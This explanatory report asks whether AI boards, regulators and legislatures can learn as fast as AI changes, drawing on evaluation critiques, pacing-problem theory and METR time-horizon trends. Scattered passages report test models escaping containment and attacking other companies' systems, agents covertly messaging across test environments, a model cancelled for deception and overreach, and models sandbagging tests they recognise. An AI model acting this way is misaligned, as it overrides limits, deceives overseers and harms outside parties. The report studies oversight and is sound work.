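# Can oversight bodies learn as fast as AI changes?

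## What oversight bodies need to know about AI

AI oversight means that people other than the builders of an AI system judge whether it is safe and lawful enough to train, sell or use. Three kinds of body have formal authority to do this. Company boards answer for what their own firm puts on the market. Regulators enforce rules across many firms. Legislatures write those rules and decide how much money and legal power the regulators get. "Overseer" here means any of the three. Most of their members have backgrounds in law, business, the civil service or politics, and few have ever trained an AI model.

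The AI systems that oversight bodies judge change within months. Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. AI looks like a hard case, though how hard depends on what an overseer has to know.

### Boards, regulators and legislatures

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a board committee for AI safety. Company leaders brief this Safety and Security Committee on safety tests before major launches, and the committee can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, its members were the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter's examples of what the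 committee covers, as reported by Fortune (2025), ranged from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models too, according to the *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

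The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most advanced models under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. The Commission says its first choice is to hold technical talks with companies, so the office must repeatedly decide whether talks with a particular company are still enough.

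The EU's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, and legislators recently had to decide when those rules would start. A package of amendments pushed the start back to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. To choose such dates sensibly, legislators need some idea of how long technical standards take to write and what the systems will be like when the rules take effect.

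### What a passed test means

If a developer tells an overseer that its new model has passed its safety tests, the overseer must decide whether the tests show what the developer claims.

A model is the program that results when developers train software on very large amounts of text, images and code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. Lawmakers wanted a fixed threshold and based it on the amount of arithmetic used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and that a former US executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher. This measure is already becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can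 now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a count of training arithmetic misses.

A model's release, when the company first lets outsiders use it, is the natural point for a decision, but sometimes it comes too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into at least one other company's systems. *Not For Private Gain* stresses that the choices that mattered in that case were about how to test and supervise an unreleased model.

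An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. *AI Safety Evaluations*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two kinds. Some evaluations test the model alone, for instance by marking its answers to a fixed set of questions (a benchmark). Others test what people can do with the model, such as an uplift study, which compares how well people complete a task with and without it. Both kinds use a proxy for the real-world risk, so a pass does not establish that the risk itself is low. To assess the risk of a biological attack, for example, testers measure whether the model gives sound laboratory advice or shortens the planning of an imaginary attack.

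Benchmark scores can be a poor measure of how a model actually behaves. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

An overseer can usefully ask what test result would have counted as a failure, since developers have often left this out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed the safety reports of three leading developers. OpenAI had given its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that o3 fell just short of its danger threshold, without explaining why or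 saying what score would have changed that conclusion. These models are long out of date, and Stein-Perlman concedes that some of the companies' choices may be sound and merely unexplained. But an overseer cannot approve reasoning that nobody has written down, and can notice a missing threshold without a computer science degree.

The overseer should also ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for a model on a test of AI research skill. When it recalculated the score to give the model several attempts at each task, as a real user would have, the result was about 0.72. The overseer should also ask whether the model was tested both with its safeguards and without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues for doing both because a model may look safe only because it is weak, in which case nobody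 has learned whether its safeguards work. Finally, the overseer should ask whether the model behaved during the test as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell test settings from real ones, and that in experiments some have underperformed on tests.

Information asymmetry underlies all of this: the company knows things about its product that the overseer does not. It knows what went into the training data, which problems came up during development and which internal results looked bad. It has some legitimate reasons to keep part of this private, including trade secrets and security. The asymmetry can also exist within a company. In May 2026, some OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were leaving messages for one another across test environments that should have been separate. Not For Private Gain could not establish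 whether anyone told the board committee about such failures before the July disclosure.

### Judging without building

Usable technical judgment is the ability to ask the right technical question, tell a good answer from a bad one, and use the answer to make a decision in time. Someone can have it without being able to train a model, much as a hospital manager can learn to question a surgeon's complication rates without learning to operate. An engineer who can train a model may still lack this judgment because they have no sense of what a fine or a delay would achieve.

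*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks whether novices, while remaining novices, can make justified judgments about which of two rival experts to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability will keep them novices at least until they have to decide, a description that fits a board member a week before a launch. He is less pessimistic than John Hardwig, another philosopher, who had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman compares the novice with a juror, who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was really there and how good the witness's eyesight is.

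The comparison applies to AI reasonably well. An overseer can find out whether the testers had the finished model or an earlier version, how long they had it, who paid them, and whether their methods have caught known faults before. The comparison is weaker on method, because opticians have a settled way to measure eyesight, while specialists still argue about whether some AI safety tests measure anything. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Cambridge researcher José Orallo describes the whole field of AI evaluation as "in disarray". When experts disagree about the method itself, background checks on them won't settle the question, so the overseer needs some understanding of the subject.

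OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model launched in September, is the kind of document an overseer would have in hand, and it gives an idea of how much they need to understand. Its assessment of the most dangerous capabilities starts only on about page 70, after chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards), deception of users, whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, and the findings of two outside evaluators. Board members don't need to be able to run these tests, but someone has to know which of them bears on the decision and notice if that test wasn't thorough enough.

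### Learning, hiring and power

People who complain that oversight is slow may mean any of three things, and a body can be quick at one and slow at another. Individuals take time to learn. Institutions take time to acquire staff and routines, including access to models and a reliable way of getting a worrying result to whoever decides. And an institution may get the power to act on what it knows late or never.

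The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce developers' duties a year after those duties began on 2 August 2025. Until then, it could talk to companies but not compel them. The European Commission says it has built the structures and skills it needs. But according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the policy group Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, four years after the enforcement power took effect. The Commission and Pour Demain may both be right, since a staff large enough to open the first cases may be far too small for the eventual workload.

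Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. By its own account, it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, and it has published test results for four large language models and examined several others before release. That is fast for a government, but being able to find a fault in a model before release does not give an oversight body the right to stop the release.

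OpenAI's board committee has that right, and in September 2026 it added expertise in about the quickest way possible, by bringing in someone who already had it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) and then evaluated frontier models for the US government. One appointment is not enough, though. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for overseeing the company. The appointment also left the US government's AI testing centre with less of Christiano's expertise. He remains a senior adviser there, but for now he stays out of all model evaluations and everything that concerns OpenAI.

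Individual legislators are notorious for learning slowly. Rusbridger's October 2026 column, *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, collects well-known examples, including a US senator asking Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook could make money from a free product. People remember these clips because they are funny, but they are little evidence of what a committee's staff know. Rusbridger's estimate that one British MP in 650 could interrogate an AI company came from ChatGPT, so it deserves no weight. His comparison with the 2008 financial crash is better. He argues that before the crash, the people who understood the relevant derivatives almost all worked for the firms selling them, and that regulators and bank boards understood them no better than politicians did.

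Yet legislatures can move quickly when they want to. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, and the new dates were in place by the start of August 2026, which is fast for a law. The change required political agreement, but nobody had to learn much about AI to make it.

### What "as fast as AI" could mean

Taken literally, learning as fast as AI changes would mean keeping up with every release. OpenAI alone launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two sister models later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It then dropped that model, which its head of safety systems said had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2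 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, 75 days after the report on GPT-6 Astra. A standing team of testers with early access might keep up with this pace for a few developers. A legislature cannot, since major laws usually take years, and it is hard to see why it should try.

New kinds of risk appear less often than new models, so it is more reasonable to expect overseers to keep up with the risks. Sometimes a new risk changes what overseers have to assess. Until mid-2025, developers defended their models by saying that they lacked dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how, within months, the four leading American developers were saying that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, but that safeguards would prevent it. In September 2026, OpenAI went further, announcing in *Path to Astra*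 that Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It launched the model that month with stronger safeguards. Overseers who had spent 2025 learning to read capability scores now needed to know how to judge safeguards.

Specialists miss new risks too. The OpenAI staff who saw agents passing messages in May did not understand what it meant, and by July around 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By early September, the company's safety report had a section on unintended communication between agents. OpenAI took about four months to go from first seeing the behavior to testing for it routinely, so it would be unreasonable to expect an outside regulator to be faster.

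The most important question is whether overseers know enough, in time, for the decision in front of them. A board has to approve or delay a launch by a certain day. The AI Office has to see that talks are failing before the harm is done. A legislator who sets a date in 2027 needs to know which facts about AI are likely to hold until then, and can ignore much of the rest. Overseers can meet this standard without knowing about most releases, but it is still demanding, because evidence about a new risk often comes slowly even to experts. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may entrench a useless rule and waiting may leave people exposed.

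This is hard to measure because the evidence comes in pieces. Researchers track AI's pace with measures such as the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent can complete about half the time. Other researchers have run experiments on teaching officials, or measured what happens when agencies hire and lose experts. The histories of drug, financial and telecoms regulators show how long whole institutions took to become competent, and the AI bodies set up since 2023 have a short record of their own. No known study follows overseers' judgment and AI's capabilities over the same period. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes fairly close. It assesses how ready governments, companies and other institutions are on six dimensions, and finds that technical evaluation and compliance checking are among the weaker ones. But it covers only a single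 date, so it can't show how fast these institutions are improving.

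## Theories of why overseers fall behind, and when it matters

The main arguments that overseers fall behind technology are older than today's AI. They were originally about cars, nuclear power, corporate laboratories and the American civil service. Applying them to AI means accepting their assumptions, some of which are easy to miss.

### Fast technology, slow law

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book about the pacing problem. In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that some technologies, such as computing power and DNA sequencing, improve exponentially, while a law describes a technology as it stood when the law was written. He also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. If all three claims hold, the gap between technology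 and law keeps widening.

Legal scholars call the slowdown in rulemaking "ossification." Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how American agencies must now produce several layers of analysis before issuing a rule, and how their lawyers can veto parts of a draft that they expect a judge to object to. Some agencies respond by issuing informal guidance instead of formal rules.

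Marchant's example of static law comes from air pollution. The US Congress tied certain legal duties to an ozone standard without allowing for changes in the standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Enforcing the old duties under a new standard would have been absurd. But ozone is not a fast-moving technology, and Congress could have foreseen the problem without learning any chemistry. The example shows that a badly drafted law can go out of date even when the people responsible for it know everything they need to.

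When a technology improves exponentially, the amount an overseer must learn usually doesn't grow as fast, contrary to another assumption behind the argument. A regulator does not have to learn twice as much about chips each time their computing power doubles. Similarly, a higher AI benchmark score matters to an overseer mainly when it comes with a new risk or makes an old test useless.

As Karanai Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, regulators often delay rules on purpose because an early rule may stifle a useful technology or address one that soon fails. So the time between an invention and its first law is a poor measure of how long overseers took to understand it.

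Marchant's remedies include laws that expire on a set date, compulsory reviews, faster rulemaking and broad principles in place of detailed rules. Most of these make a rule easier to change, but someone still has to know what to change it to. According to another chapter of Marchant and colleagues' book, authorities often renew expiring rules without looking at them carefully.

### Early ignorance, late control

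David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people must know about the harm while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that they rarely do.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs Collingridge's argument that attempts to control a technology fail both early and late, using his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Now everyone knows about the harm, but so much else depends on cars that change is slow and expensive.

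Collingridge's dilemma differs from information asymmetry because the industry lacks the knowledge too, as carmakers did with smog in 1908. An overseer can reduce an asymmetry by demanding documents or hiring someone from the industry. When nobody knows the answer, better-trained overseers are not enough, and somebody has to do the research. AI oversight has both problems. A developer's unpublished test results create an asymmetry, but the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another puzzled the company's own staff too.

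Collingridge's solution was to prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Running an AI model only on a company's own computers is more corrigible than letting people download it, because the company can still withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copies.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If prediction is impossible, nobody can tell whether future mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense. In 1908, nobody could even have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy rejects the choice between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. Genus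 and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find a similar idea in Collingridge's own work, that experience with similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes with a technology they do not yet understand.

The historical record supports this more hopeful view, at least for some risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, so regulators who know what a pollutant does can control it even when it comes from a new kind of engine. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to control because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes. But their risks arise in a limited number of places run by competent organizations, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

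The article also identifies three kinds of risk that remain hard to manage: those that cause harm in a newly discovered way, those that depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, and those that come from broad, poorly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI clearly belongs in the last group and probably in the other two. As with nuclear power, few organizations build the most advanced systems. But nuclear and aviation regulators learned much of what they know by watching standardized designs operate for years, while AI developers replace their models within months.

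### Learning from what others know

Even when a company or university has the answer, an overseer must be able to absorb it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to an organization's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the organization already knows.

In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned Lisp, another language, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. In organizations, some people act as "gatekeepers" who follow an outside field and explain new developments to their colleagues. But a gatekeeper is of limited use if the colleagues know too little to follow the explanation. Relying on one gatekeeper is especially risky when a field moves quickly and it is unclear who needs which information. A board that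 appoints one AI specialist and leaves the subject to that person takes the same risk.

Hiring technical experts helps an overseer less than one might expect, because new staff can take a long time to become useful. They have to learn the organization's routines, what it needs and which colleagues know what, and they learn much of this only by working there.

Cohen and Levinthal's most worrying idea is "lockout," in which an organization that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. It no longer recognizes the signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to invest. If it later decides to invest, it has to learn more, with less existing knowledge to build on. For the same reason, a legislature that knows nothing about AI may be slow to notice that it needs advisers.

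This argument may apply less well to overseers, because Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies that wanted to invent things, and an overseer only has to judge. Their statistical work also examined how much companies spend on research, not whether latecomers caught up. And lockout depends on new knowledge building on old. When it doesn't, a newcomer has less to catch up on. For example, when electronic calculators replaced electromechanical ones, some established manufacturers left the industry because what they knew had lost much of its value.

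Companies also gain absorptive capacity as a by-product of their own research. Most overseers do no research of their own, but those that test AI models themselves, as UK AISI does, may get a similar benefit. On this theory, testing would be worth doing even when a developer's own results are honest.

### Why an official would bother to learn

An overseer's knowledge depends on individual officials deciding that learning is worth the trouble. Gailmard and Patty (2007) built a mathematical model of that decision in *Slackers and Zealots*. In each of two periods, an official chooses a policy within limits set by a legislature. The result also depends on circumstances that only an expert can foresee, and becoming an expert takes effort.

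Some officials, called "zealots," care about the results of policy, while "slackers" care only about pay. Private employers pay more than the government in the model's second period, and the legislature cannot offer bonuses for expertise. It can offer discretion, or more freedom to choose the policy, which only zealots value.

A zealot weighs the effort of learning against better policy now and a chance of more influence later. Staying in the job also means giving up a higher salary, which offsets some of the benefit. The future benefit counts only if the official keeps the job, so a zealot is willing to put more effort into learning when the job is more secure.

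The model has two possible outcomes. In one, which the authors liken to a "regime of clerkship," officials don't learn and all leave after the first period, and the legislature allows no discretion. In the other, "politicized competence," the zealots learn and stay, and they use their discretion partly to pursue their own aims. Neither outcome produces neutral experts who faithfully carry out the legislature's wishes, because an official who doesn't care about policy has no reason to become an expert. If this applies to AI, the people most willing to master the subject for a government salary will tend to be those with strong views about it.

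But the model assumes that expertise acquired in the first period still works in the second. Gailmard and Patty set the effort of learning too high for one period's benefit to justify, but low enough for two periods' benefit to justify. If all expertise expired after one period, officials would have to learn again each time, the benefit would never justify the effort, and even the zealots would stop learning. Clerkship would be the only outcome left. Real expertise does not expire all at once, so this is an extreme case, but it suggests that fast-moving AI weakens an official's reason to study it. The model also includes an opposing effect, because expertise is worth more when circumstances are less predictable, and AI is not very predictable.

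Gailmard and Patty also assume that expertise is worth more inside the government than outside it. That is reasonable for knowledge of an agency's files and procedures, but much less so for the ability to evaluate a frontier model, which AI companies also want. Their demand gives officials more reason to learn the skill, but also makes them less inclined to stay. In a later model, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that quite different personnel policies work depending on whether private employers value what officials learn.

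### The case that overseers can keep up well enough

These worries matter less if overseers seldom need the newest knowledge. Much of what they need to know stays useful for a long time, such as how to read a test, spot a conflict of interest, and insist on evidence before accepting a claim. They can ask who paid the testers and what score would have counted as a failure for next year's model as well as this year's. Legislators can also write rules about outcomes. A ban on discriminatory hiring applies whether a manager, a simple formula or a language model rejects the applicant, so it does not need an amendment when the model changes.

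Dickinson takes this furthest, arguing that legislators should rarely write new laws for new technologies. General laws on fraud, contracts and negligence already cover most of the harm, and judges can apply them to new facts case by case. Lawmakers who try to be more specific have to guess where the technology is going.

Dickinson's main cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. The act made it an offense to "exceed authorized access," so once every office had computers, an employee who checked personal email at work was arguably breaking federal law. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of reading in 2021. The act aged badly, but the phrase that caused the trouble was broad rather than technical. The courts, which Dickinson trusts to adapt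 the law, also took decades to settle what the phrase meant.

A narrower version of the argument is easier to accept. *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the example of scammers who use AI to imitate a relative's voice from as little as three seconds of audio. The method is new, but the fraud was already illegal, and four US agencies had announced that they would use existing law against such abuses. The commentary still calls for a new, more agile regulator to deal with unknown harms from AI itself.

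Someone still has to establish whether an outcome rule has been broken. The ban on discriminatory hiring may stay the same for decades, but showing that a particular AI system discriminates takes someone who can test it. Outcome rules therefore reduce the expertise the legislature needs but increase what the enforcement agency needs. Judges also need some expertise. In the United States, they must check that expert scientific evidence rests on a valid method, and according to Andrew Askland's introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, this duty has driven many judges to educate themselves. Karanai Margan warns that a company may also game an outcome rule by achieving the specified result without fixing the underlying problem, and an overseer needs technical judgment to notice.

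Durable knowledge has a similar limit, because questions stay useful for longer than the knowledge needed to judge the answers. For example, an overseer can always sensibly ask whether a model was tested under realistic conditions. But an overseer who doesn't know that some models can now tell a test from real use may accept an answer that was good enough a few years ago.

The case for waiting on courts and general law also assumes there will be time to put things right. Courts can compensate a scam victim, but they can do little about a biological attack that a model helped someone carry out. Overseers' lag therefore matters most when the harm would arise in an unfamiliar way, would be hard to reverse, and calls for a decision before it happens. The launch of a model with a dangerous new capability can meet all three conditions, while much everyday AI regulation meets none.

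### A simple model of an overseer's knowledge

How far overseers fall behind depends partly on how quickly their knowledge goes stale. A model invented for this report illustrates the effect. Let K be the amount of usable technical knowledge an overseer has. Each year the overseer gains r units through training, hiring and experience. Knowledge goes stale at an annual rate d and leaves with departing staff at an annual rate a, so K changes by r − (d + a)K each year. K stops growing when gains equal losses, at K = r/(d + a).

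If knowledge has a half-life of h years, d is about 0.693/h, which is 0.139 for a half-life of five years and 0.693 for one year. The table shows where K settles if the overseer gains 1 unit a year and a is 0.10, meaning it loses roughly a tenth of its knowledge each year as staff leave.

| | Five-year half-life | One-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.19 | 1.26 |
| Half as many departures | 5.30 | 1.35 |
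| No departures | 7.21 | 1.44 |
| Twice the yearly gain | 8.38 | 2.52 |

If knowledge has a five-year half-life, halving departures raises the overseer's total knowledge by about 27%. With a one-year half-life, halving departures adds only 7% and eliminating them adds 14%, because most of what a departing expert knows would soon have been out of date anyway. Doubling the inflow of new knowledge doubles the total in both cases, so inflow matters far more than retention when knowledge goes out of date quickly. With a one-year half-life, the overseer would have to learn more than three times as fast to keep its original 4.19 units.

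The model leaves out the central point of absorptive capacity, that people learn faster when they already know something. One way to add it is to let each existing unit of knowledge bring in another 0.1 units a year. In this example that exactly offsets the departures, so the results match the "no departures" row, where the improvement is big if knowledge lasts and small otherwise. Permanent lockout, in which an early starter stays ahead for good, would require a much stronger effect. With a one-year half-life, each unit would have to bring in about 0.8 new units a year.

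The model also treats staff turnover only as a loss, although a new hire may have fresher knowledge than the person who left. Long service can also have drawbacks. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer their members have worked together.

The most important omission is durable knowledge, and including it changes the advice. Suppose a fifth of what the overseer learns is lost only when people leave, while the rest also goes stale, with a half-life of one year. The total then settles at about 3 units, 2 of them durable. Halving departures raises the total by roughly 70%, to about 5.1 units, which makes keeping staff very valuable again. Such an agency would want long-serving people who know how to judge evidence, and a steady supply of newcomers or specialists on secondment who know the latest systems.

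## How fast AI systems change

The half-lives of one and five years in that model were assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly an overseer's knowledge of AI goes out of date. Researchers have measured how quickly AI systems improve, which is different but is the best place to start.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, produces the best-known measure of AI's pace. According to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents tend to fail more because they can't string many steps together than because they lack the skill for any one step. The length of the tasks an agent can finish is therefore a useful summary of its ability.

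METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then gives an AI agent six tries at every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that tracks how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

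p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to be reliable. In the 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%, which makes b about 0.86. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured at the start of 2026, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The same curve would put its 80% horizon at about an hour and its 99% horizon at about a minute and a half. The 99% figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. An official deciding whether an agent may run something important unattended should care more about these high-reliability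 horizons than about the 50% horizon.

People often misread the headline number in other ways too. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish much faster, so it does not mean that an agent can work alone for that long. Success also varies by task, so an agent does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do.

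### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. The last column of the table below converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time, with METR's range | Growth in a year |
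|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Old | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Old | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days (no range given) | 17-fold |

If the length of the longest tasks AI can do doubled every 131 days, a briefing that gave that length correctly would understate it by a factor of seven a year later, or by a factor of between five and eleven given METR's range. If a legislature took two years to pass a law based on that briefing, the figure would be nearly 50 times too small by the time the law passed.

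Some of the apparent speedup comes from the change in tasks. On the new set, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them is steeper even though neither model changed. METR thinks the new set is better, but that the two sets probably differ slightly in difficulty.

Errors in the human timings seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend to allow for failed human attempts and for guesswork about tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the timings could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analyst could not test whether METR had used more skilled people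 on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

A steady doubling time also need not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used METR's 228 tasks to check how much harder longer tasks are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, going from a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This partly explains the faster trend since 2023. The horizon still grew more than fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, both 2025 models.

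Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the objection further and argues that AI has no unit of improvement that, like the degree Celsius, is the same size everywhere on the scale. If so, we can strictly say only that some measurement of AI is improving exponentially, not that AI itself is. Such a measurement can still help an overseer decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, for example by showing that agents can now do a day's hacking work when they once managed an hour's, whether or not the steps in between were equal.

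### When models outgrow the tests

METR warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The best models reached horizons of that length within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

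This surprised specialists. In January 2026, a researcher who now works at METR forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* recounts that after Opus 4.6, the researcher thought that forecast was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The post also questions whether the measure still makes sense at that length. A month of software work usually splits into parts that several people can do at once, so a month-long task may be many shorter ones.

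In November 2026, METR replaced the tasks again with a set that includes more open-ended and much longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), near the fast end of METR's January range. A working week is about 40 hours, so the researcher's first forecast now looks too low and the second perhaps too high, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

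Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, partly because people have to check suspicious successes by hand. In May 2026 it had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Publication can add more delay. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 47 days after recording them. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the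 model could fully automate AI research.

### Other tests and real work

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test independent of METR, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. On either setup, the top score rose from under 1% to more than 70% in about eight months. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores is another example of how much a score depends on how testers run the model.

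Prices have changed just as fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, halving in a little over three months. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a much steeper fall than the average. Price matters to overseers because it limits who can use a capability. A regulator who learned in 2025 that only a few rich organizations could afford some dangerous use of AI should not assume this is still true.

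All these measures favor work that a computer can check. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check. Developers train models heavily for checkable tasks because they can automatically reward a model each time it gets one right.

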